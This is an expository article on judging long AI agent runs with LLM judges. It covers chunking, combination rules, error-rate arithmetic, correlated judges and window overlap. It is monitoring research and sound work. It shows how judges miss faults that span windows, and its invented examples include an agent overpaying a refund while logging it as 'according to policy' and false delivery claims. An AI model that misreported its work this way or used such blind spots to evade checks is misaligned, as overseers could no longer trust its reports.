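# Judging long AI agent runs in parts: chunks, steps and hierarchies

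## What it means to judge a long agent run in parts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each attempt, or run, leaves a record that developers need to check to work out whether the agent did the job. People are slow at reading these records. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators needed about 20 minutes per customer-support run and 30 minutes per data-science run, even though they only had to review errors that a model had already flagged. Developers therefore hand much of the reading to a second language model, called the judge.

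A judge can read the record of a run whole or in pieces. If it reads in pieces, some rule has to combine the judgments on the pieces into a verdict on the run. The way the record is divided and the rule for combining judgments both affect which bad runs are accepted and which good runs are rejected.

### A ten-step run

In an invented example, loosely modelled on the customer-support desk that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge* to test judges, a customer wants to return a pair of headphones.

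1. The agent looks up the customer by email address and finds the account.
2. It fetches the order: headphones, $80, delivered nine days ago.
3. It reads the returns policy: 30 days, with 15 percent off the refund if the box is open.
4. It asks whether the box is open. The customer replies that it is.
5. It runs the eligibility check with a mistyped order number and gets an error.
6. It repeats the check with the right number. The result: eligible, refund $68.
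7. It refunds $80. The payment tool reports success.
8. It emails a return label.
9. It adds a note to the account: refund issued according to policy.
10. It tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the run ends.

The payment tool lets the wrong amount through, as a real payment system would. Mohammadi's environment likewise pays out a refund that breaks the shop's rules.

The ordered record of all this (messages, actions and results) is a *trajectory*, or simply a run. Its text form, which the judge reads, is the *transcript*. A *step* is one agent action, with its reasoning and the result that came back. Logging software often divides steps further into *spans*, which are single units of activity. Step 7 might appear as one span for the model call that chose the refund and another for the tool call that paid it. A *chunk*, or *window*, is a group of consecutive steps, such as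 steps 4 to 6, that a judge reads separately from the rest.

The *judge* is a language model asked to assess a trajectory or part of one. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the simplest case as ŷ = J(x, C). The judge J takes the thing under evaluation, x, and some supplied context, C, such as the task and the grading instructions, and returns a verdict ŷ, which may be a score, a preference or a written critique. Beyond what the model learned in training, all its evidence has to be in x and C. Splitting a run replaces one large x with several small ones, and each of them leaves something out. (An *agentic judge* can make up for missing evidence by using tools to look for more before it decides.)

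### Why anyone splits a run

A ten-step run fits easily into one prompt, but most runs of current interest are longer. *Interlock* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, counted 32,370 runs. They averaged about 84,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 28 model turns and 42 tool calls, and one in twenty passed 171,000 tokens. Some runs are far larger, and *Transect* (Pilditch and Voudouris, 2026) analyses a test of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens.

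Token count is only one way to measure a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes that changed the outside world twice, and those two changes were what mattered. They also note that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so a run is often long because it is going badly.

The simplest reason to split a transcript is that it does not fit into the judge's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) gave whole logs of software-engineering runs to three 2026 models, and between 23 and 29 percent of the logs were too long, depending on the model.

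Judges also miss things in transcripts that fit in their context window. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that score or compare agent runs, accuracy held roughly steady below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The judges also tended not to penalize a safety violation at the end of a run if it followed a string of harmless, successful turns. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the longest quarter of its runs, judges scored 4 to 13 percentage points lower at labelling steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error.

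Giving a judge shorter inputs may not stop it from losing accuracy on longer runs. Longer runs tend to come from harder tasks, so length is probably not the only cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge working through a failure log step by step lost accuracy with length even faster than one that read the log in a single pass. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method tested had close to zero accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure.

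Another reason to judge a run in parts, even a short one, is to stop the agent before it makes a mistake. To keep an agent from paying out the wrong refund, someone needs a judgment at step 7, before the agent has taken steps 8 to 10.

### Four views of the same run

The least a judge can be given is a single step. A judge given only step 7 sees that the agent decided on a refund, paid $80 and got a confirmation, and none of that looks wrong. Madvil and colleagues' system is close to this, assessing each span separately but sometimes with context from neighbouring spans. But even a single span can include a lot of context. As Pisupati and colleagues define it, a span includes the input that the call received, which for a model call late in a run may be most of the conversation so far.

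A window shows several consecutive steps. If the headphone run is split into steps 1–5 and 6–10, the second window contains both the authorised $68 and the $80 payment, so a judge can catch the mismatch. Three-step windows would split the run between steps 6 and 7, and no judge would see the two amounts together.

Window sizes vary widely between systems. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains a small model to predict failure while an agent is still working, uses windows of at most three steps and trims each action to 700 characters and each result to 900. Inspect Scout, a program for scanning transcripts, splits them only when it has to, into segments that fit within 80 percent of the judge's available context, according to Meridian Labs' documentation page *Multi Agent*. The position of the cut also matters, because a careless cut can separate an action from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even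 Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a splitter that searches for a safe place to cut between a minimum and a maximum window length.

A judge can also get a step together with everything before it. At step 7, this judge sees the $68 but not whether the agent will notice and correct the overpayment at step 8. Pisupati and colleagues built their dataset this way, with one call per step. The judge gets the history and the tool list that the agent had, but no later steps and none of its own earlier verdicts, as it would when judging a live run. Without the later steps, a judge can object too early. In one of their examples, the judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step by a coding agent, and the human reviewer, who could see the full run, ruled that it should not have.

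Finally, a judge can read the whole transcript and return a verdict for every step. Fan and colleagues' judge does this in a single call, labeling each of the agent's messages +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful), and then labeling the final result. The prompt instructs the judge to rate each step only on the information available to the agent at the time. The judge therefore has to disregard the later part of the transcript, which is different from not having seen it.

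The term "step-level" covers more than one of these arrangements. Pisupati and colleagues' judge and Fan and colleagues' judge both return a verdict on each step. But Pisupati and colleagues' judge makes a separate call for every step and never sees the ending, while Fan and colleagues' judge makes one call and sees the whole run. For Fan and colleagues, "step-level" describes only the output. For a system that gives the judge isolated spans, it also describes the input. To interpret a report that step-level judging beats whole-transcript judging, readers need to know whether the judge's input or its output changed.

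Mohammadi's experiments show how easily splitting a run can be confused with telling the judge to check each step. The "step judge" there gets that instruction but reads the full run in one call. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs, then subtracted the share of the correct originals that the judge flagged from the share of faulty runs that it flagged. For faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, the difference was 1.00. It fell to 0.69 when the same model saw the same full run but had to assess only the reply. Neither setup split the run, so a gain credited to splitting could come from the instruction instead. The runs had only about six steps, so the result is weak evidence about long transcripts.

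### From partial judgments to a verdict

Where a judge returns several partial judgments, a *combination rule* turns them into one.

- The mean rule averages the step scores.
- The minimum rule gives the run the score of its worst step.
- The product rule multiplies the step scores together.
- The last-step rule keeps the score of the final step and ignores the others.
- The *any-failure rule* fails the run if any chunk or step fails. Madvil and colleagues use it by default.
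- A threshold rule fails the run when the share of failed parts exceeds a set limit.
- A filtered rule counts only certain kinds of failure, for instance those in model calls but not those in tools.
- An all-must-fail rule fails the run only if every part fails, which suits steps that serve as backups for one another.

The scores often come from a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step. In some systems, a judge writes a short *note* on each chunk, and a later judge reads the notes and decides without using a formula.

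The resulting verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a bad run that the judge accepts, such as the headphone run if nobody notices the extra $12. A *false fail* is a good run that the judge rejects. If the agent had paid $68 at step 7, failing the run over the mistyped order number at step 5 would have been a false fail. The false-pass rate is the share of bad runs that the judge accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of good runs that it rejects, so overall accuracy can be high even when one of these rates is also high. *AgentHorizon* (2026) notes that rejecting successful runs makes agents look less capable than they are and removes useful examples from training data, while accepting invalid runs does the reverse.

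### Three questions put to a judge

So far the question has been whether the run succeeded, and for the headphones it did not. Developers also ask where a run went wrong and how good each step was, and these questions need separate answers.

Researchers define where a run went wrong in different ways. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if the run would have succeeded had that one action been correct and the later steps adjusted to it. The earliest such error is the *decisive step*, which is step 7 in the headphone run. Wang and colleagues look instead for the earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure. They had a language model annotate 88 failed runs in which humans had already labeled the decisive step, and in 37 of them the model placed the origin earlier. Both answers can be right, since an agent may adopt a false belief long before it takes the action that ruins the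 task.

How a step is rated also depends on the labelling convention. The agent made a mistake at step 5 but fixed it at once. At step 9 it recorded a refund as "according to policy" when it wasn't. Fan and colleagues would mark step 9 as −1, because under their rule an error spreads to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something independent. Emailing the return label at step 8 is arguably independent. Another labelling scheme could mark only step 7 as wrong.

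A judge can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Mohammadi's smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, named the right step for about 75 percent of the faults it detected, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs. It might be of some use to someone who already knows that a run failed, but it is useless for deciding which runs to accept because it rejects nearly all of them. In a milder case, the best judge that Fan and colleagues tested matched human labels on 81.6 percent of steps but got the first error right in only 65.8 percent of runs.

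The best way to read a log can depend on whether the judge is asked to name an agent or a step. Zhang and colleagues tested both questions on logs from teams of agents, asking which agent was responsible and which step was decisive. On their shorter logs, with the correct answer to the task supplied, GPT-4o named the right agent in 54 percent of cases and the right step in 12.5 percent when it read the whole log. When it went step by step, it named the right agent in 35 percent and the right step in 25.5 percent.

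Later models are better at finding both the right agent and the right step, but they still find the agent much more often. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that Anthropic's Opus 5 finds the right agent in 82 percent of the longer logs and the right step in 36 percent. Some of that gap is expected, since picking from a handful of agents is easier than picking from an average of 29 steps. The sample was also small. The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that it contained 28 logs.

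However, Fan and colleagues found that accuracy on steps and accuracy on the final outcome rise together across 20 models, with a correlation of 0.81. Their models range from 3 billion parameters to the large commercial systems of early 2026, so much of the correlation probably arises because stronger models are better at both kinds of judgment. The correlation is less useful for choosing between models of similar strength. Some Llama and Qwen models had about the same accuracy on outcomes, around 57 percent, but differed markedly on steps.

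## How combination rules change error rates, by calculation

Suppose a judge has scored each of the K chunks in a run between 0 (faulty) and 1 (fine), and let sᵢ be the score of chunk i. For rules that use pass-or-fail verdicts, let fᵢ be 1 (fail) when sᵢ is below a threshold t, and 0 (pass) otherwise. The table gives the formulas for the main combination rules and their results, with t = 0.5, for two invented runs of fifty chunks. In the clean run, every chunk scores 0.95. In the faulty run, one chunk scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.95.

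| Rule | Formula | Clean run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (Σ sᵢ) / K | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | min sᵢ | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Product | ∏ sᵢ | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| Geometric mean | (∏ sᵢ)^(1/K) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Top-k mean (k = 3) | mean of the k worst sᵢ | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Any-failure | fail if Σ fᵢ ≥ 1 | pass | fail |
| k-of-K (k = 2) | fail if Σ fᵢ ≥ k | pass | pass |

The top-k mean is the average score of the k worst steps. The name comes from monitors that score how suspicious each step is, so the worst steps have the highest scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried it with the three most abnormal steps of each run. When low scores are the bad ones, the top-k mean is the minimum if k = 1 and the mean of all the scores if k = K.

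The any-failure rule, which fails a run if any chunk fails, is the same as applying the threshold t to the lowest chunk score, because at least one score is below t exactly when the lowest one is. The k-of-K rule likewise applies the threshold to the k-th lowest score.

### Fifty chunks and one fault

Now suppose the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of clean chunks and correctly flags 90 percent of faulty ones. Assume for now that its errors are independent, and that a bad run has one faulty chunk whose fault shows within that chunk.

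Under the any-failure rule, a good run passes only if all fifty chunks escape a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.98^50, or 36 percent, so 64 percent of good runs fail. A bad run passes only if the judge misses the fault and also raises no alarm on the 49 clean chunks. That chance is 0.1 × 0.98^49, or 3.7 percent. Writing a for the false alarm rate per clean chunk and d for the chance of catching the faulty one, the general formulas are:

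- false-fail rate = 1 − (1 − a)^K
- false-pass rate = (1 − d)(1 − a)^(K−1)

The low false-pass rate is partly due to false alarms. The judge misses the fault in 10 percent of bad runs, but in most of those it flags a clean chunk, so the run fails anyway. These runs account for 6.3 percentage points of the 96.3 percent of bad runs that fail. If a person reviews the flagged chunks and clears the false alarms, the false-pass rate rises to 10 percent. The reviewer would also have to separate an average of 0.9 true alarms from 0.98 false ones in each bad run.

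Mohammadi's measure corrects for this luck by subtracting the share of clean runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. The judge in the example scores 88 points on a single chunk and 33 on the fifty-chunk run. The score equals (d − a)(1 − a)^(K−1), so each extra clean chunk lowers it by 2 percent of its value.

| Chunks | Good runs that fail | Bad runs that pass | Per-chunk false alarm rate that would keep false fails at 5% |
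|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 8.3% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 64% | 3.7% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.2% | 0.026% |

Strictly, K should count checks rather than chunks. Madvil and colleagues' system checks each model call separately for instruction following, reasoning, avoided answers and errors, and a call fails if it fails any of these checks. Four checks on each of fifty chunks make 200 checks, so with a 2 percent false alarm rate per check, a good run would fall in the bottom row of the table. The system also passes failures up a tree, from single calls to the agent to the whole run. Under the default rule, this layering doesn't change the error rates, because the whole run fails whenever any call fails.

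Requiring more than one flag to fail a run fails fewer good runs but misses more runs with a single faulty chunk. Raising the threshold from one flag to two lowers false fails from 64 to 26 percent but raises false passes from 3.7 to 41 percent. With a threshold of three, the figures are 8 and 76 percent. A run with one faulty chunk can yield only one true alarm, so any other flags needed to fail it must be false alarms.

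### Averaging and multiplying scores

The mean dilutes a single bad chunk. In a fifty-chunk run, lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.1 lowers the mean by 0.85/50 = 0.017, and a clean run whose chunks happened to average 0.93 would look the same. The harm depends on how much clean scores vary. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of fifty has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the bad chunk shifts it by only 1.2 standard deviations. A cutoff that failed 5 percent of good runs would then pass roughly two thirds of bad ones. In a ten-chunk run, the same bad chunk shifts the mean by 2.7 standard deviations, and a cutoff with the same 5 percent failure rate would pass about 15 percent of bad runs.

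*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, reports a case in which averaging diluted errors. It ranked language models with a process reward model that averaged step scores and with a stricter score that penalized the first error. The lowest-ranked model scored about 52 percent below the top one under the stricter score, but only 23 percent below it under the average. The paper attributes the smaller gap to partial credit for valid steps inside flawed solutions.

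The product of the chunk scores drops sharply when one chunk is bad, but it also falls as the run gets longer. Ten scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.60, and fifty multiply to 0.08. A ten-chunk run with one chunk at 0.1 and the rest at 0.95 scores 0.063, slightly higher than a flawless 54-chunk run with every chunk at 0.95. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early study of process reward models, scores solutions with the product and notes a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

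Whether this penalty is unfair depends on what the scores mean. If 0.95 is the probability that a chunk is right, given that the earlier chunks were, then the product is the probability that the whole run is free of errors. A run with fifty separate 5 percent chances of error probably does contain one. The penalty is unfair if 0.95 is just the score a judge gives to any chunk that looks fine. If the judge habitually gave 0.999 instead, the product for the same run would be about 0.95.

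Some process reward models instead forecast, at each step, the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that neither the product nor the minimum suits these scores, because successive forecasts depend on each other. If the forecast stays at 60 percent for fifty steps, the estimated chance of success is still 60 percent, but the product of the fifty forecasts is practically zero. The last-step rule is the natural choice because the final forecast is based on the whole solution.

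When scores are used only to rank attempts at the same task, the product penalises longer attempts. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how easily this changes the top choice. In pools of 32 solutions to maths problems, Zheng replaced one solution with a copy of another that had a step deleted. The top choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scoring model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average, though the difference was not statistically significant in three of them. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so it tends to raise the product even if it leaves a gap in the argument. However, a changed choice may still have the right answer.

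The geometric mean removes the length penalty, since ten scores of 0.95 and fifty scores of 0.95 both give 0.95. It keeps some of the product's sensitivity to very low scores, but less as the number of scores grows. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, chose it for solutions to visual maths problems because one badly misread fact in a picture can invalidate everything after it. They add a small constant to each score so that a single zero doesn't make the whole result zero. Their solutions averaged about four steps in a sample they audited. One score of 0.0001 among four would pull the geometric mean down to about 0.1. Among fifty chunks, with the other 49 at 0.95, it would pull the mean down only to 0.79.

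### Correcting the threshold for length

The any-failure rule can work on long runs if the judge raises fewer false alarms per chunk. To hold the false-fail rate at some level α, set 1 − (1 − a)^K equal to α and solve for a:

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K)

For fifty chunks and α = 5 percent, this gives a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per chunk, a twentieth of the example judge's rate. Dividing α by K gives nearly the same answer and does not require independence, because the chance of at least one alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chunks' separate chances.

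The usual way to lower the false alarm rate is to set a stricter threshold, which also catches fewer faults. How many fewer depends on how well the scores separate clean chunks from faulty ones. If both kinds of chunk have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, a judge that catches 90 percent of faults at a 2 percent false alarm rate would catch only 60 percent at 0.1 percent, and 38 percent of bad fifty-chunk runs would pass. With the threshold corrected for ten-chunk runs, 21 percent of bad runs would pass. The correction keeps the false-fail rate level as runs get longer, but the false-pass rate rises.

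A threshold can only be tuned if the scores are fine-grained. Madvil and colleagues' judges mostly score spans from 1 to 5, which leaves four useful cutoffs. A nominally finer scale may not help. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter judge to rate customer-service runs from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to have failed. It rated 640 of the 660 runs at 100, including all 64 successful ones, so any cutoff that flags any runs also flags every successful one. A developer also needs about 3,000 independent clean chunks without a single alarm to be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent.

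*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold from whole runs. It takes runs known to be good, records the most suspicious score in each, and places the threshold so that only the tolerated share of good runs should ever cross it. These extreme scores already reflect how long the runs are and how the scores within a run depend on each other, so the method doesn't need to assume independence. With the paper's settings, a 5 percent limit requires at least 116 good runs, and with fewer the method never rejects a run.

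Sadhuka and colleagues tested a corrected threshold on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. When they used a judge's uncorrected scores with a target of 40 percent false alarms, they got 60 percent. The corrected threshold lowered false alarms to 12 percent, but the share of bad runs caught fell from 84 to 36 percent. Much of that loss came from reacting only to the single worst score. When they combined the scores so far into a running measure of evidence and corrected the threshold for that measure, they caught 78 percent of bad runs with 31 percent false alarms.

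A single threshold for runs of every length controls only the average false-fail rate. Long good runs may still fail more often than short ones. A developer who wants to avoid that needs a separate threshold for each range of lengths, with enough good runs in each range to set it.

### When errors are not independent

A second look at a chunk, from another judge or another sample from the same judge, reduces missed faults less when both looks tend to miss the same ones. If each look misses a fraction m of faults and the misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is m² + ρm(1 − m). For example, if each look misses 10 percent of faults and the misses are independent (ρ = 0), both miss only 1 percent.

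Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations on a simpler task, choosing the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, by the formula, a second look would reduce a 10 percent miss rate to only 6 percent. Their main panel, five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which would reduce the miss rate to 2.9 percent. The more accurate judges shared more of their errors, and judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

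A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 when deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, adding more judges would never raise the effective number above about 2.6. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces noise, so it does not directly give error rates for the any-failure rule. The items that every judge gets wrong are more informative for that rule, because no way of combining the votes can correct them.

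Mohammadi's repeated samples from one judge of agent runs show the same limit. A majority vote over three samples missed 42 of the 50 runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. In 32 of those 42, no sample had flagged the run. Failing a run if any sample flagged it raised the catch rate for this fault from 16 to 36 percent, but it also raised false alarms on clean runs from 1 to 2 percent. If 5 percent of runs were faulty, the share of flagged runs that were faulty would drop from 82 to 70 percent.

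Second looks can also cut false alarms if a second judge rechecks each flagged chunk and only the alarms it confirms are kept. In the fifty-chunk example, a good run has one alarm on average, so rechecking adds few judgments. If the judges' errors were independent, false fails would drop from 64 to 2 percent, with false passes at 19 percent, which is a better trade-off than the stricter threshold gave. But if the two judges' false alarms had a correlation of 0.56, 44 percent of good runs would still fail.

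If the judge's errors are correlated within a run, however, the any-failure rule fails fewer good runs. Suppose that a tenth of good runs use a tool whose output the judge tends to misread, and that the judge flags 20 percent of the chunks in those runs and none in the others. The average is still 2 percent per chunk, but only 10 percent of good runs fail instead of 64 percent. If bad runs have the same mix, fewer of them fail because of a mistaken flag on a good chunk, and the false-pass rate rises from 3.7 to 9 percent. A developer who knows only the average rate per chunk cannot predict the rule's error rates on whole runs.

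### When few runs are bad

False-pass and false-fail rates do not depend on how many runs are bad, but the value of an alarm does. Precision is the share of failed runs that really are bad. If a share π of all runs is bad, and the judge fails a share D of the bad runs and a share A of the good ones, then:

precision = Dπ / (Dπ + A(1 − π))

If 50 of 1,000 fifty-chunk runs are bad, the original any-failure rule fails 48 of the bad runs and 604 of the 950 good ones, for a precision of 7 percent. Under the bell-curve assumption, the rule with the corrected threshold fails 31 bad runs and about 48 good ones, which raises precision to 39 percent. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were bad, precision would be 11 percent even with the correction.

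Test sets with many failures make a detector's precision look better than it would be where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector caught 63 percent of failures at a 10 percent false alarm rate, and its precision was 98 percent on a test set in which 87 percent of runs had failed. They calculate that its precision would be 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent if 1 percent did. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace it.

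Small test sets add uncertainty. Mohammadi's larger judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the true rate could have been as high as 3.6 percent. At a 5 percent fault rate, its precision might therefore be anywhere from 55 to 100 percent.

A developer may care more about the runs that pass. Under the original any-failure rule, 346 good runs and 2 bad ones pass out of the 1,000, so less than 1 percent of the accepted runs are bad. That could suit someone who is collecting training examples and can discard most runs. It would badly mislead someone measuring the agent, since the reported success rate would be 35 percent when the true rate is 95 percent.

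### Matching the rule to the failure

If one wrong act can ruin a run, as the overpayment did in the headphone example, the minimum and the any-failure rule fit best. The mean fits poorly because forty-nine good chunks do not make up for a wrong payment. The main task is then to keep the number of checks small. The 98-action run that Wang, Wen and colleagues described changed the outside world only twice. If two of the fifty chunks in the example contain every action that can do lasting damage, and the rule counts only those two, 4 percent of good runs fail and 9.8 percent of bad ones pass. This works only if the wrong act is in a chunk that the rule counts.

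Pooling flags across chunks works better when a bad run has many small faults. If a bad run has ten slightly faulty chunks and the judge catches each of them only half the time, failing the run on three or more flags would pass 2.8 percent of such runs and fail 8 percent of good ones. The same rule passed 76 percent of bad runs when there was only one fault. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar difference with scores computed from a model's internal activity. Pooling several of the worst steps tended to work better on arithmetic, where a wrong answer mildly disturbed several steps, while using the single worst step still worked on agent runs dominated by one moment of giving up.

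Redundant attempts need the all-must-fail rule. Suppose an agent tries three sources for a document, and only the third works. With the example's error rates, the any-failure rule would fail this successful sequence 99 percent of the time, because the judge correctly marks the first two attempts as failures. The all-must-fail rule would fail it only 1.6 percent of the time. But if none of the three sources worked, the all-must-fail rule would still pass the sequence 27 percent of the time, because the judge has to mark all three attempts as failures. A run that contains both retries and irreversible acts can use all-must-fail within each group of attempts and any-failure across the groups, as long as someone can tell which steps were attempts at the same thing.

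## What a judge loses when it sees one window at a time

The error rates calculated so far assume that every fault is visible within at least one window, but some faults are visible only across several. Suppose a user asks an agent to furnish a small office and says at step 2 that it may spend at most $500 in total. The agent buys a desk for $300 at step 12 and a chair for $260 at step 70, overspending by $60. A judge that reads the run in separate windows of twenty steps passes every window, because the first contains the limit and only the desk, while the fourth contains the chair but not the limit.

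No combination rule can fix this, because each of those windows could also come from a good run. The first would look the same if the agent had bought nothing after the desk, and the fourth would look the same if the limit had been $600. A judge that passes every window of those good runs must also pass every window of the bad one. The rule then receives only passes, as it would for a good run, so it can't fail the bad run without failing good ones too.

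A judge that flags more often will catch some of these runs, but only by luck. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, then planted four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because its input was the same.

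Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a general account of this loss for long documents. They write the share of the ideal score that a split system keeps as a product:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(combination) × ρ(model)

The first factor is the share of the ideal score that a perfect combiner could still reach if every partial output were perfect. The other two cover mistakes in combining the outputs and mistakes on single chunks. If the first factor is 0.5, the system can reach at most half the ideal score, however good the model is. The tests used retrieval, question answering and summarization, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

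The first factor depends on what each chunk's reader must return. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. The answer may be lost if each reader returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk, but a later reader can find it if each returns the two smallest. Likewise, if each window's judge reported the amounts spent, a later judge could add them up. Systems that pass notes are based on this idea.

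### Six kinds of missing information

The table gives variations on the office run, again with twenty-step windows.

| What the window lacks | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| An early instruction | The user rules out used furniture at step 2. The agent orders a used bookcase at step 45. | False pass |
| A total | The purchases of $300 and $260 break a $500 limit. | False pass |
| Repetition | The agent repeats the same failed search every 25 steps. | False pass |
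| The result of an action | One window ends as the agent places an order. The next begins with a declined card. | Either |
| Evidence for a final claim | At step 90 the agent says that everything will arrive by Friday. The delivery dates are at steps 13 and 71. | Either |
| A later correction | The agent orders the wrong lamp at step 50 and cancels it at step 65. | False fail |

Missing an early instruction can also cause a false fail. If the user had allowed used furniture, a judge that saw only step 45 might object to the used bookcase. Whether the judge passes false delivery claims or fails true ones depends on whether it accepts statements it can't check.

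*Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) offers indirect evidence that missing context can produce unfounded criticism. It had a language model review long academic papers, first in one pass and then section by section. Splitting restored dropped content for two of the three papers, but it also added a few unsupported claims where the cuts removed context. The paper treats its counts of unsupported claims as unstable.

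Repeating the original task in every window is an easy fix for the problem in the first row of the table. It doesn't help with instructions that the user adds midway, unless those are collected and repeated too. It also doesn't help the judge notice that the total exceeds $500, since $300 and $260 are each below that amount.

A judge may still miss a fault when all the steps needed to see it are in one window. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data over many turns, accuracy fell when the earliest turn the agent needed was further back. The test did not cover judges, but a judge that has to connect step 2 with step 70 faces a similar difficulty.

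### Where to cut

Splitting a run at a fixed token count keeps every window within the judge's limit, but it can cut a message in half. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) split legal documents into equal-sized pieces because finding the sections was not straightforward, and they referred to each other anyway.

Windows with a fixed number of messages keep each message whole, but their sizes vary with message length. *DimMem* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for chat assistants, used windows of 15 messages on one dataset and 25 on another, where messages were shorter. Window sizes probably vary even more in agent runs, where a one-line command can return thousands of lines.

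Cutting after a tool result keeps the result with the action that produced it. The splitter in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* looks for a safe point to cut, but if it finds none before the maximum window length, it cuts at that length, which can separate an action from its result.

A new user instruction is a natural place to split a customer-service conversation. It is less useful for an agent that receives one instruction and then works alone for a hundred steps, because the whole run becomes one window. Earlier instructions also usually still apply in later windows.

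The end of a subtask is a good point at which to judge whether it succeeded, but something has to locate that point first. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a system for judging models' written reasoning, cuts the text at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. It does not have a language model mark the boundaries, because the model's boundaries changed from one sample to the next and the model might alter the text.

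A small trained model might choose boundaries more consistently. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward General Semantic Chunking*, trained one to find changes of topic in Wikipedia articles. Their system then splits overlong pieces at the most likely remaining boundary and merges very short pieces with a neighbour. A model for agent runs would need its own training data, and a change of topic does not always mark the end of a subtask.

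A window can also contain steps that aren't consecutive. A developer could group every payment in the office run and repeat the spending limit above them, which would expose the overspending with little extra work. In *When Does Overlap Help?*, Chen and Sun (2026) tested a related idea for retrieving steps from agent runs. They grouped steps by tool, by the people or things mentioned, by subgoal and by similarity, and allowed a step to belong to several groups. Overlapping groups helped when the steps needed to answer a query shared both a tool and an entity, and hurt when they shared neither. Grouping by tool alone would miss the spending limit, because it is in a user message and involves no payment tool.

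There seems to be no published comparison of these cutting rules for judges of agent runs.

### What overlap buys

Suppose each window contains W steps and starts S steps after the start of the previous one. S is called the stride, and neighbouring windows share W − S steps.

Take two steps that are g steps apart. The best chance of seeing both is in the last window that starts at or before the earlier step. That step can be at most S − 1 places after the window's first step. The later step is then S − 1 + g places after it, and still falls inside the window if S − 1 + g ≤ W − 1. The two steps are therefore certain to share a window only if:

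g ≤ W − S

At greater distances it depends on where the cuts fall. The chance is (W − g)/S for distances between W − S and W, and zero from W upwards. A run of N steps needs about N/S windows of W steps each, so the judge reads about W/S times the length of the transcript. With windows of twenty steps:

| Stride | Reading cost | Greatest distance certain to fit | Chance that steps 15 apart share a window |
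|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1× | 0 | 25% |
| 16 | 1.25× | 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 2× | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 4× | 15 | 100% |

Even without overlap, a cut separates only 5 percent of neighbouring steps. A small overlap fixes those cases with little extra reading, but it doesn't help much with distant steps. In the office run, the limit and the chair are 68 steps apart, so a window must be at least 69 steps long to hold both. If the judge reads twice as much in total, the windows must be 136 steps long to guarantee that one holds both, and a hundred-step run would fit in a single window of that length.

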